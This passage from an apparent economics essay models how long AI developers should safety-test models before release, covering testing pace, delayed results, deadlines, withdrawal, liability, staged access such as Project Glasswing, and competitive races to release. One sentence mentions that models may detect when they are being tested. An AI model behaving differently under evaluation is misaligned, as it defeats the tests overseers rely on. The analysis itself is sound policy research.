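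Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, solved a similar problem for engineers looking for the one design out of N that works. If a is the price of a test and d is the delay cost of a round of testing, the engineers should split the tests into roughly √(2Na/d) rounds, starting with the designs most likely to work. With 50 designs and a delay cost per round equal to the price of one test, that is about ten rounds. If a round of delay costs more than testing all N designs, the engineers should test them all at once.

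Cheaper tests favour larger batches, while faster tests favour smaller ones. Drug companies used to make and test five or ten compounds at a time, and moved to hundreds or thousands when new methods cut the price of each test. But Loch and colleagues point out that a technology that makes tests both cheaper and faster can push the best batch size either way. Automating a safety test may make it both cheaper and faster, so the best batch size could rise or fall.

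### Choosing the pace

Running ten tests at once may cost more than ten times as much as running one. Moscarini and Smith (2001) give two reasons in *The Optimal Level of Experimentation*: faster work draws on less capable researchers, and teams working at the same time tend to duplicate each other's results.

Suppose that running n tests a day costs $100,000 × n², and that delay costs a flat $400,000 a day. The cost per test, including delay, is then (400,000 + 100,000n²)/n, which is lowest at two tests a day, where it is $400,000. If the delay cost rises to $1.6 million a day, the best pace is four tests a day, at $800,000 per test, compared with $1 million at two tests a day. The continuation region still shrinks when delay becomes more expensive, but less than it would if the developer could not speed up.

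Moscarini and Smith study a decision maker who can change the pace at any moment. There are two states and two possible actions, and evidence arrives as a noisy running score, as in the continuous version of Wald's problem. Doubling the pace n doubles the information per day. Testing costs c(n) per day, and this cost rises ever more steeply with n. The decision maker also discounts future payoffs at a rate r. While testing continues, the value V of the decision maker's position satisfies

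rV = max over n of { −c(n) + n × 2μ²p²(1 − p)² V″ }

The left side is the value lost by postponing the payoff for a day, and the right side is the net gain from a day of testing. At the best pace, the cost of speeding up slightly, c′(n), equals the factor that multiplies n. Substituting it gives

rV = n c′(n) − c(n)

The right side rises with n, so the best pace rises with V. If c(n) is n², the best pace is √(rV), so it doubles when the position is worth four times as much.

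In the earlier example, withholding is worth nothing and releasing a safe model is worth $100 million, so V is highest when p is low. The developer should therefore test fastest just before release and slowest just before giving up on the model. The option to gather more information is most valuable when p is near the break-even point, but an impatient developer does better to put off expensive bursts of testing until a large payoff is close. When the evidence points towards withholding, the developer has little to gain from hurrying. If keeping the project open costs nothing in itself, the project can linger indefinitely without a decision.

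For many cost functions, including n², average spending on tests rises over time. Moscarini and Smith note that drug trials fit this pattern, because they go through three phases of increasing size. This is weak evidence, since US regulators prescribe the phases.

A higher discount rate narrows the continuation region. In the example, it would also lead the developer to test faster near the release threshold and slower near the withholding threshold.

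These changes in pace depend on the kind of loss that delay causes. With a flat daily cost, the best pace is constant. If delay costs b only when the model is safe, b(1 − p) replaces rV in the last equation, and the best pace rises only moderately as the evidence improves. If c(n) = n², for example, the developer should test 34% faster at p = 10% than at p = 50%.

### Results that arrive late

Extra staff cannot always shorten an individual test. If a result takes weeks to arrive, the developer must choose between waiting for it and starting more tests without it. Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017) analyse this choice for clinical trials in *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response*.

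In their model, the unknown is how much better a new treatment is than the standard one. As in Chernoff's model, it has a normal prior. Doctors treat patients in pairs, one with each treatment, and each pair's result arrives after a fixed lag. At first the doctors recruit patients without seeing any results. Once results start to arrive, the doctors can use them to decide whether to keep recruiting. When they stop recruiting, some treated patients' results have not yet arrived, and the doctors wait for these before choosing a treatment.

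The best plan depends on the prior estimate of the new treatment's net benefit:

- If the estimate is far from zero, the doctors should choose a treatment at once, without a trial.
- If it is moderately far from zero, they should run a trial of fixed size, and finish recruiting before the first result arrives.
- If it is close to zero, they should run a sequential trial, in which they are still recruiting when results begin to arrive.

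A shorter lag can remove the middle option. In one of the paper's examples, cutting the lag from 1,000 pairs to 500 leaves only a sequential trial or no trial.

Chick and colleagues applied the model to SIRIUS, a trial that compared drug-coated stents with bare metal ones for opening blocked heart arteries. It recruited 1,058 patients in about seven months and followed each for a year, so recruitment ended before the first one-year result. At that rate, the pipeline would hold 907 pairs. The researchers assumed that each pair cost $200, that the decision would affect two million later patients, and that future benefits lost 1% of their value per year.

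With a prior estimate near zero, a sequential trial of up to 2,000 pairs was worth about $20 million more than a trial the size of SIRIUS, and about $10 million more than the best fixed-size trial. Where the sequential plan did best, it recruited about as many patients as the alternatives or more, so the gain did not come from smaller trials. Doctors following the plan would choose the better stent at least 96% of the time, and results from the pipeline would reverse their provisional choice at most 3% of the time.

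A very small trial was never the best choice, because any trial meant waiting a year. If the new stent is expected to be worth an extra $1,000 per patient, postponing its adoption for a year costs about $20 million, while recruiting 100 pairs of patients for the trial costs only $20,000. If the doctors run a trial, they should therefore recruit enough patients to learn something from it.

Slower recruitment would leave fewer patients in the pipeline and make early results more useful. But in the stent example it lowered the total value of the trial, so the doctors should not slow recruitment just to benefit from early stopping.

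*Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of two-arm group-sequential trials* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2023) reports that, in general, if the lag between recruiting patients and measuring their outcomes is longer than a quarter of the recruitment period, early stopping loses at least half of its expected reduction in patient numbers. One trial it describes recruits eight patients a month and measures outcomes after a year, so by the time researchers have results from the first 66 patients, they have recruited another 96. *Evaluating Efficiency of Platform Trials Under Delayed Outcomes Using Treatment Throughput* (Mukherjee and Wason, 2026) covers trials that test several treatments at once and replace each one when it is finished. These trials finish testing significantly fewer treatments than planned if the lag is more than two-thirds of the time it takes to recruit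 patients for one treatment.

The saving in time shrinks much less. Mukherjee and colleagues found that trials with early looks at the data finish sooner on average than trials without them, even when the lag is long. For an AI developer whose biggest loss comes from delay, finishing sooner matters more than paying for some tests whose results come too late to use.

### Human studies and automated tests

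A six-hour automated safety test delays results by less than 1% of a 30-day campaign, so the developer can stop almost as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Human-uplift studies, by contrast, compare people who have the model with people who don't, to measure how much the model helps with a dangerous task.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. All of them started together and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers had expected 19% of the group without AI and 40% of the group with it to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did, so the study had too little statistical power to rule out a substantial effect. By the time this was clear, all the participants had already been taking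 part for weeks.

The earlier 30-day example shows when such a study is worth the wait. In one version, automated tests cannot expose 1 point of the 5% prior, here because those failures appear only when people work with the model for weeks. After the 28-day automated campaign, these hidden failures account for about $208 million of expected harm. Starting an eight-week study after that campaign would cost about $276 million in lost benefit, at $5 million a day, so even a perfect study would not be worthwhile. If the study instead starts on the same day as the automated tests, it adds only 28 days and costs about $138 million. It is then worthwhile if it would expose at least two-thirds of the hidden failures, or somewhat fewer if the automated tests keep running in the meantime.

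A developer could avoid more of the delay by starting the study earlier, with a previous version of the model, but the results would be weaker evidence about the new one. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the study by Hong and colleagues, who gave participants each model as it came out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends using one version throughout, because updates make it hard to tell which model caused an effect. However, the developer may have already replaced that version by the time the results are ready.

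One option is to use these studies for something other than a release decision, since a late result can still improve the prior for the next model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that regulators and designers do not currently need a single go/no-go answer from such studies, and recommends prioritizing detailed description over statistical power.

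### Hard deadlines

So far, the developer could always run another test. A hard deadline, such as the end of a government access period, removes that option. The next table uses the noisy test from the two-state problem. The test has a full cost of $10 million, and 90% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones pass it.

| Tests left before the deadline | Test again when p is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% to 32% |
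| 2 | 8% to 44% |
| 3 | 7% to 53% |
| No deadline | about 7% to 55% |

The two boundaries move closer together as the deadline approaches, and meet at the break-even point of 20% when no tests are left. Most of the movement is again at the upper end, where release takes several good results. At p = 50%, for example, two passes would be enough to justify release, but they are too unlikely to make testing worthwhile, so the developer should start only if there is time for at least three tests. Chernoff's boundary narrows even without a deadline, and a deadline makes it narrow faster.

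A short window can also be worthless when tests are free and only a failure is conclusive. In the 30-day example, if tests can expose every failure and a replacement is due on day 120, the developer would withhold the model without any tests. Five clean days wouldn't change that decision, because p would still be 3.1% and the expected harm from release, about $620 million, would exceed the expected benefit of about $560 million. Any window of six days or less is worth nothing for the same reason. A ten-day window is worth about $155 million, a 20-day window about $340 million and a 30-day window about $378 million.

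Faster testing can make a short window worthwhile. If the developer doubles the detection rate by running twice as many tests a day, the five-day window is worth about $178 million before subtracting the extra spending. Late results reduce a window's value. An eight-day window is worth about $83 million if results are immediate, but nothing if each result takes two days to analyse, because only six days of testing count.

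## Limited release and withdrawal

In the examples so far, release is final and reaches everyone at once. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can offer it to a few users first and switch it off if something goes wrong. The developer then keeps learning about the model after release, and H, the harm expected from releasing an unsafe model, shrinks to the harm done before withdrawal.

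### What withdrawal does to the stopping rule

Suppose an unsafe model would do $200 million of harm a day for 100 days. H is then $20 billion, as in the 30-day example. If the developer could always discover the failure and withdraw the model within ten days, H would be at most $2 billion. With the same prior, detection rate and delay cost as before, the clean-testing formula gives

T = 10 × ln[(1/19) × 40] ≈ 7 days

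instead of 30. The developer gains 23 days of use but releases far more unsafe models. Seven days of testing catch only about half of them, compared with 95% in the longer campaign, and p is 2.4% at release instead of 0.25%. The expected harm from release is about $50 million either way, because p is ten times as high and H is a tenth as large. If withdrawal could keep the harm below $950 million, the developer should release the model without testing it at all.

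This shortcut depends on withdrawal working. If there is a 10% chance that withdrawal fails and the full $20 billion of harm follows, H is $3.8 billion and testing should last 14 days. If the chance is 25%, testing should last 19 days.

### When withdrawal does not limit the harm

A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model and try to remove its safeguards. H is then $20 billion again, and the developer should wait for the full 30 days' worth of evidence. As a compromise, the developer could offer the model on its own servers first and publish the weights later, treating these as separate decisions with different values of H.

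A thief who copies the weights is in the same position as someone who downloaded them. Since theft can also happen before release, the calculation should include only the risk that release adds.

Some harm happens too fast for withdrawal to prevent. The $2 billion cap was based on the assumption that harm builds up steadily, but a single cyberattack could do most of its damage within hours. Other harm continues after the model is withdrawn, for example if the model has already helped someone make a biological weapon.

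Users may also come to depend on the model. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. If withdrawal is possible but would cause $1 billion of disruption, H rises from $2 billion to $3 billion and testing should last four days longer. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are costly to undo and whose effects can be learned only after they begin. They work out when a regulator should promise not to reconsider its approval.

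### Choosing when to withdraw

A developer who can withdraw a model needs a threshold for doing so. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) combines testing before release with learning after it. In the first phase, the decision maker pays for noisy tests, as in Wald's problem, and can release the product, abandon it or test again. In the second phase, the product is on the market and evidence arrives free, possibly at a different speed, but each day brings a benefit if the product is safe and a loss if it is not.

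The best plan has three thresholds for p. The decision maker releases the product at the lowest, withdraws it at the middle one, and abandons testing at the highest. Between the middle and highest thresholds, a product is too doubtful to keep on the market but still worth testing, because tests before release do not expose the public to it.

Withdrawal is final in this model, so the decision maker should put up with some expected losses in case later evidence clears the product. Suppose an AI model brings a net benefit of $5 million a day if it is safe and a net loss of $20 million a day if it is not. Keeping it on the market breaks even at a p of 20%. Let r be the chance per day that a newer model replaces it, and suppose a running score of incidents moves up or down by an average of μ per day, with a variance of 1. Solving the equations for the second phase gives

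odds at withdrawal = break-even odds × (1 + 1/k), where k(k + 1) = r/(2μ²)

If r is 1% and μ is 0.1, the developer should withdraw the model when p reaches 48%. If μ is 0.2, the evidence is stronger and the threshold rises to 71%, because a clear answer is likely to come sooner. These thresholds are high, and a developer who could suspend the model, test it privately and then restore it would have much less reason to wait.

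*A sequential test for the drift of a Brownian motion* (Zhitlukhin, 2020) allows any number of reversals, each with a fixed penalty. There is also a penalty for each day before the first decision and for each day spent with the wrong one. There are again two states, and the rule has one level of certainty for making the first decision and another for reversing it. The middle row of the table is Zhitlukhin's example, in which the penalty for a day of waiting is two-thirds of the penalty for a day of being wrong. The other rows use the same equations with different penalties.

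| Price of a reversal, in days of being wrong | Certainty needed to decide | Certainty needed to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 77% |
| 15 | 89% | 92% |

If reversing a decision causes no loss, the decision maker should choose at once and switch whenever the evidence favors the other option. As the loss from reversing grows, the first decision becomes more like a final one. The mathematical model assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that evidence arrives equally fast after either decision. In AI, wrongly releasing a model may be much worse than wrongly withholding it, and a withheld model produces no evidence from public use.

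### Approval, withdrawal orders and liability

Henry and colleagues also consider a firm that pays for the tests and earns the same amount per day whether or not its product is safe. Without regulation, it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. They compare three remedies: making the firm liable for harm, ordering it to withdraw the product when the evidence is bad enough, and combining such withdrawal orders with required approval before release.

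The best remedy depends on how much of a safe product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If none does, full liability is enough, because the firm faces the same gains and losses as society. Much of a vaccine's benefit goes to others, so full liability would make the firm give up on testing too easily, release too late and withdraw too early. The best liability payment is therefore less than the harm.

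A regulator could instead order withdrawal at the point where liability would have led the firm to withdraw. The firm would then test for longer before giving up, because it would keep its earnings from an unsafe product until the order came. When the benefits to others are large, the best policy combines approval with withdrawal orders and drops liability. It also makes the standards for approval and withdrawal more lenient than would otherwise be ideal, because stricter ones would discourage the firm from paying for tests. When those benefits are small, the regulator should keep the ideal standards and use liability to stop the firm from testing a doubtful product for too long.

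The researchers see a similar pattern in practice. Most consumer products are lightly regulated before sale, but their makers face substantial liability. Drugs must go through strict trials, and their manufacturers are rarely liable. Aircraft are in between. The Boeing 737 MAX went from first flight to certification in 394 days, whereas drugs take an average of 12 years from pre-clinical testing to approval in the United States. This fits the theory, but comparing a few industries cannot rule out other explanations.

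### Beta tests and taxes on harm

A developer can also limit the harm by limiting the number of users. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this kind of beta test over two periods. In the first, the developer releases an AI system to n users, which produces information about its harms with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something and α is less than 1. In the second, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

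If the expected benefit to society exceeds the expected harm, everyone should get the system at once. Otherwise, the best size for the test is

n = κ × [αΛN/κ]^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. N is the whole population, and Λ is the expected future gain per person from having the information, divided by the expected net loss from giving one more person access now. For example, if N is 100 million, κ is 1 million, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.01, the test should have 250,000 users. A developer who believed that Λ was 0.02 would want a million.

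Developers are likely to choose too large a test, because they ignore most of the harm to other people and may be more optimistic about the risk. Economists usually propose a tax equal to the harm, but optimism weakens its effect. Suppose an unsafe system would do $2 billion of harm, and releasing it would bring $50 million of benefit. A regulator who thinks p is 5% expects $100 million of harm and would block the release. If the developer thinks p is 0.5%, it expects a tax of only $10 million and goes ahead. Limited liability weakens the tax further, because a developer ignores damages it could never pay.

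The regulator could tax expected harm in advance, using its own estimate of p. But an optimistic developer also overestimates the chance that a beta test will lead to a profitable release, and the tax has to correct for that too. The regulator would need to know what the developer believes, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic. A single tax rate per user therefore cannot produce the right size of test for every developer.

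Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy instead. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the number of users. After seeing the results, it either approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal. The limit works even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and so releases the system to as many users as the limit allows. In an earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reached a weaker conclusion, because developers also chose how innovative to make their systems and the policy did not guarantee that they would choose well.

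The regulator still needs a good estimate of how much a small test would reveal. Suppose most failures are hidden from the developer's own tests, as in one version of the 30-day example. A trial with 1% of users would cause at most $10 million of expected harm if harm is proportional to use, but the chance of seeing a rare failure may also be proportional to use. If full release would expose the failure at 10% a day, the trial would expose it at only about 0.1% a day, and four clean weeks would be very weak evidence that it is absent. Small trials work best when the developer can choose users who are especially likely to find the problem, or can monitor users much more closely.

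### Waiting for evidence or learning from use

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty about AI's harms is a reason to adopt it slowly. In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman, a new technology may or may not eventually cause a disaster. The longer none happens, the less likely one becomes, so p falls as it does during a clean test campaign. It falls equally fast however many people use the technology. If a disaster strikes, some of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it. Adoption should therefore start in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and spread as p falls.

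In the numerical example, p starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming, and half of the industries using the technology could not abandon it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because faster growth means more capable technology and so a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters less.

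These numbers are not a timetable for AI. The new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so adopting it at first would bring risk without any benefit. According to the paper's formula, the first industry should adopt it after about 18 years in the slower-growth case and about nine in the faster one. Faster growth therefore makes adoption start earlier but finish later.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first of two periods equals the share of people who adopt it. Suppose AI brings each user a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI also does damage of 4 per user, and both periods count equally. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if p, the probability that AI is harmful, is below 25%. The table shows how many people should adopt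 AI in the first period.

| p | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everyone | Everyone | Two-thirds |
| 26% | Nobody | Everyone | Just under half |
| 35% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |

(These figures come from solving the model directly, because two formulas printed in the January 2024 draft do not follow from its own equations.)

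When adoption is reversible and p is at most 40%, society should accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful. When adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimist more cautious and can lead a mild pessimist to start. Guerreiro and colleagues represent irreversible release by giving the future no weight, so a beta test then has no purpose. In Gans's version, a partial release can still be worthwhile because people who have not yet adopted AI can be spared harm.

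If laboratory tests revealed harms as well as use does, Gans's model would give no reason to speed up adoption. If adoption were also irreversible, the model would support delay for optimists, as Acemoglu and Lensman do. They therefore disagree mostly about where the evidence comes from. Gans argues that laboratory tests are weakest when harm depends on how people respond to AI, as with students who lose motivation. This case for learning from use is stronger when models can detect that they are being tested. But learning from use is a bad way to discover a failure that could do catastrophic damage the first time it appears.

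### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Under a plan called Project Glasswing, companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft would use it to look for weaknesses in their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) explains that the aim was to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. But it wanted users to eventually be able to deploy models of this class safely at scale, according to a statement quoted in WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*.

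Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The company was adding about 150 organisations to the project. A week later, nine weeks after the project began, it released two successor models. According to the website mythos.one, Claude Fable 5 was open to the public but passed high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Claude Mythos 5 lifted some of these safeguards for trusted partners. The site's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes the same division for the next models. Fable 5.1 became generally available on September 1, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

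Guerreiro and colleagues cite Glasswing as an example of the beta testing in their model. Like a beta test, it reached a limited group first, but its main purpose was to give the partners time to repair software that attackers might otherwise exploit. A beta test shows whether a model is harmful, and Anthropic already believed that Mythos could help attackers. In the stopping rule, the delay mainly reduced H, whereas a test changes p.

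The later releases are closer to a policy that Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk industries can adopt a technology freely while high-risk ones must wait. Anthropic separated requests and users, rather than industries, by risk. This lets most people benefit from the model sooner, but it works only if the safeguards identify dangerous requests correctly.

### How long a head start should last

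*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the choice that Anthropic faced. A developer gives a new model to defenders and chooses how many weeks to wait before attackers can use it too. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Attackers have to either find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from a shipped patch. Each side can attempt one step a week, and a better model raises the chance of success.

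The average number of weeks a step takes is 1 divided by its weekly chance of success. The following average times for a single flaw are based on the paper's estimates for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The attackers' times leave out the shortcut of studying a patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks for defenders to ship a patch | Weeks for attackers to be ready |
|---|---|---|
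| Nobody | 13 | 12 |
| Both sides | 10 | 7 |
| Defenders only | 10 | 12 |

Giving the model to both attackers and defenders speeds up both groups but helps attackers more because they have fewer steps to complete. Giving it to defenders alone lets them ship the patch first on average. The developer extends this head start until the protection gained from another week no longer exceeds that week's delay cost. The best head start therefore gets shorter as the delay cost rises, and if the cost is high enough, the developer should release the model to everyone at once.

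For Mythos Preview, the best head start in the paper's main case is 24 weeks. This figure deserves little weight because it depends on weekly chances of success that the researchers got by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. Some head start was best in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied these estimates, but the variation came from differences between the five personas. Since all five ran on the same model and saw the same evidence, they could easily share the same errors.

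The researchers also chose the delay cost rather than estimating it, trying a range of values and picking one at which an intermediate head start was best. At that cost, the best head start is 24 weeks with two flaws to repair but only 12 weeks with one. These figures have less support than the conclusion that early access helps defenders when they need more time than attackers and the model does not leak.

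The nine weeks between the start of Glasswing and the release of Fable 5 are not directly comparable with these figures, because attackers in the model gain all the new capabilities as soon as the head start ends. The public could not use some of these capabilities in Fable 5, so defenders may have kept part of their advantage after most users gained access to it.

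## Competition between developers

Suppose the developer in the 30-day example now has a rival that is testing a similar model and has a 5% chance of releasing it on any given day. If the rival releases first, many customers will settle on its product, and the developer's own model, if it is safe, will be worth $300 million less. This $300 million is the first-mover advantage, the extra value of releasing before a rival.

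### A rival that may release first

Each day of testing now carries an additional expected loss of 5% of $300 million, or $15 million. Adding this to b raises the delay cost from $5 million a day to $20 million, and the clean-testing formula gives

T = 10 × ln[(1/19) × 100] ≈ 17 days

instead of about 30. The shorter campaign catches 81% of unsafe models instead of 95%. At release, p is 1% instead of 0.25%, and the expected harm is about $200 million instead of $50 million. A regulator would leave most of the $300 million out of b, because it is a transfer between two companies.

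If the developer also expects to pay for only a tenth of any harm, it uses $2 billion for H in its own calculation. The first day of testing would then save it $10 million and cost it $19 million, so it releases the model at once, with p still at 5%. The expected harm is $1 billion, of which the developer expects to pay $100 million. Without the rival, the same developer would have tested for about seven days.

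Adding the risk of a rival's release to b is only an approximation, because the rival can release first only once. Once it does, the $300 million is lost, b falls back to $5 million, and the developer should return to the 30-day plan. Being beaten therefore costs slightly less than the formula assumes, and correcting for this lengthens the plan from 17 days to about 18.

The approximation also assumes that the rival is equally likely to release on any day. If the rival has announced a date, the developer should either release just before it or accept being second and test for the full 30 days. With the numbers above, releasing first is better only if the announced date is after about day 8. Before then, p is still so high that releasing early would add more expected harm than the $300 million is worth.

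Finally, the 5% is fixed, so the rival doesn't respond to what the developer does. A real rival would, because it is also deciding when to stop testing and release.

### When both developers choose

Suppose two developers start testing on the same day, each bears the full harm from its own model, and each can see that the other's results are clean. Whoever releases second loses $300 million. If both planned to release on day 30, either could gain by releasing on day 29, because it would get the whole advantage of being first by giving up one day of testing. Expecting this, the other would plan for day 28. The planned dates keep getting earlier until about day 8, when each developer would be equally willing to release first or second.

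One developer therefore releases on day 8, when p is about 2.3%, and the other on day 30. The extra risk cancels out the first developer's whole advantage, so it expects to do no better than the second. If they could make a binding agreement to wait until day 30 and split the advantage, each would be about $150 million better off. A minimum testing period imposed on both would have the same effect.

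Pre-emption means releasing early to get ahead of a rival who would otherwise release first. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed it in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), for two firms deciding when to adopt a technology that becomes cheaper over time. The threat of pre-emption can make the first adoption happen earlier, until going first is worth no more than going second. In the AI example, the falling risk corresponds to the falling price.

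An early version for software came from Zeephongsekul and Chiera in 1995. As Ruggeri and Soyer describe it, two producers offer programs that do the same job. A producer who releases at time t has a chance A(t) of making a sale. This chance is low at first, because the program is unreliable, and low again at the end, because it is obsolete. If the rival releases earlier, at time s, the producer's expected profit is

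price × [1 − A₂(s)] × A(t) − cost(t)

where A₂ is the rival's chance of a sale. A program with a 60% chance of selling on its own thus has only a 30% chance if the rival went first with a 50% chance. The cost includes testing and repairs, and repairs are more expensive after release. Zeephongsekul and Chiera looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of release dates from which neither producer would gain by moving alone.

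Their game assumes that one producer's sale shuts out the other, an assumption Ruggeri and Soyer think could suit a market with one customer making one purchase. It also assumes that each producer knows the other's chances of success. Later researchers found that the solution covered only a special case and was hard to compute. The game leaves out harm to third parties, and neither producer learns anything from the other's release.

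### One firm with a choice between testing and release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes both. It starts with a single firm and two periods. A safe model earns a profit of 1 in each period it is on the market. An unsafe model causes a disaster in the period it is released. The firm then pays L and withdraws the model, which does no further harm. The second period has a weight of δ relative to the first. The firm can release the model at once or spend the first period on a test that exposes an unsafe model with probability u and never fails a safe one.

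Releasing at once is worth (1 − p)(1 + δ) − pL. Testing first, and releasing only after a clean result, is worth δ[(1 − p) − p(1 − u)L]. Comparing these values with each other and with zero gives three thresholds:

- Releasing at once beats never releasing if p < (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + L).
- Testing first beats never releasing if p < 1/[1 + (1 − u)L].
- Releasing at once beats testing first if p < 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − u)]L).

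Suppose L is 4 and the two periods count equally. If the test catches 80% of unsafe models, the firm should release at once when p is below 24%, test when p is between 24% and 56%, and give up when p is above 56%. If the test catches only 40%, the firm should release at once when p is below 33% and give up when p is above 33%, so it never uses the test.

A test is irrelevant in this way whenever u is below δ/(1 + δ), which is 50% when the periods count equally, because release is itself a perfect test in this model and the firm earns money while that test runs. If the second period counts four times as much as the first, the test must catch at least 80% of unsafe AI models to matter, because those it misses do their harm in the more heavily weighted period.

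This result depends on the firm being able to stop an unsafe model's harm by withdrawing it. If the harm continued in the second period regardless, even a weak test would be worth waiting for at some values of p.

### How much of the harm a developer should pay for

Society's thresholds have the same form. The total benefit, 1 + C, replaces the firm's profit, where C is what users gain for each dollar of profit, and the full harm H replaces L. The firm therefore chooses the socially best timing when

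L = H/(1 + C)

If users gain $3 for each dollar of the developer's profit and the harm is $20 billion, the right liability is $5 billion. This is less than the full harm for the same reason as in the vaccine example in the last section. By the same formula, the developer who bears a tenth of the harm has the right incentives if it also receives a tenth of the benefit.

The formula does not correct for pre-emption, so a developer with the right liability would still release too early in order to win the $300 million in the earlier example.

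### Releasing too soon, or waiting for the other firm to try

In the version with two firms, each model is unsafe with the same probability p, and the risks may be correlated because developers build models in similar ways. Firms that release together split the market equally. If one firm releases alone in the first period and its model proves safe, it keeps a share k of more than half when the other enters the market. Test results are private, but everyone sees whether a released model was safe.

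The table shows two cases calculated from the paper's formulas. In both, p is 60%, a safe model serving the whole market earns $100 million per period, liability is also $100 million, and the two models are either both safe or both unsafe. Each entry is one developer's expected profit in millions of dollars.

| First-period choices | Test catches 90%, first mover keeps 90% | Test catches 75%, first mover keeps 60% |
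|---|---|---|
| Both release | 10 | 10 |
| Developer releases, rival waits | 16 | 4 |
| Developer waits, rival releases | 4 | 16 |
| Both wait | 14 | 7 |

When the first developer to release keeps 90% of the market, each developer does better by releasing than by waiting for its test results, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and earn 10 each, although they would have earned 14 each if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Raising liability from $100 million to above $120 million would make waiting the better choice, whatever the rival did.

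When the first mover keeps only 60%, the problem is reversed. The rival's release would show for certain whether the developer's own model is safe, and the developer would lose little by releasing second. Each firm wants the other to take the risk, so both wait and earn 7, although they would have earned 10 by releasing together.

Correlation thus gives a firm something to learn from its rival, but it can also strengthen the race. With a perfect test, a firm has nothing to learn from its rival's release, and the gain from going first is

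δ × (chance that both models are safe) × (k − ½)

because being first matters only if the rival later has a safe model to sell. At a p of 60%, both models are safe 16% of the time if the risks are independent and 40% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. If this gain is larger than the expected loss from a period of early release, both firms release. If it is between half of that loss and all of it, each firm will release only if it expects the other to, because two firms that release together also share the loss. Choi and colleagues describe early release in this situation as driven by the fear of missing out.

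Waiting can also be worthwhile when the risks are independent, because a firm that waited has the market to itself if its rival releases an unsafe model and has to withdraw it.

For the general case, the paper sets liability equal to one period's profit and weights the periods equally. The outcome then changes twice as p rises. If k is 80%, firms can release too early when p is between 50% and about 62%, and too rarely when p is between about 62% and 73%. Above 73%, neither firm would release in the first period even if they coordinated, so competition causes no distortion. A larger first-mover advantage widens the range where firms release too early. More accurate tests can make either problem better or worse.

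These percentages are not estimates for AI. They are high because liability is low. If liability were four times a period's profit, early release would stop being profitable at a p of 20% instead of 50%. "Too early" and "too little" are also measured against the firms' joint profit. When the possible harm to society is very large and the periods count equally, society does best if neither firm releases in the first period. Premature release is then a social problem, but holding back to watch the other firm is in society's interest.

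To reduce premature release, Choi and colleagues suggest weakening first-mover advantages and making models less alike, for example by supporting open-weight models and giving academics more computing power. Support for open weights is hard to reconcile with the rest of their analysis, which assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe model. They also accept that governments may have little influence over either factor, in which case regulating risky releases directly may be justified.

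### Stopping development under a shared risk

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose when to stop building more advanced technology, rather than when to stop testing it. The firms know the hazard, meaning the chance per unit of time that a disaster ends all profits for both. No evidence arrives, and p plays no role. The hazard rises as the more advanced firm moves forward. It comes from development, so it disappears once both firms have stopped for good, and they can go on selling what they have built.

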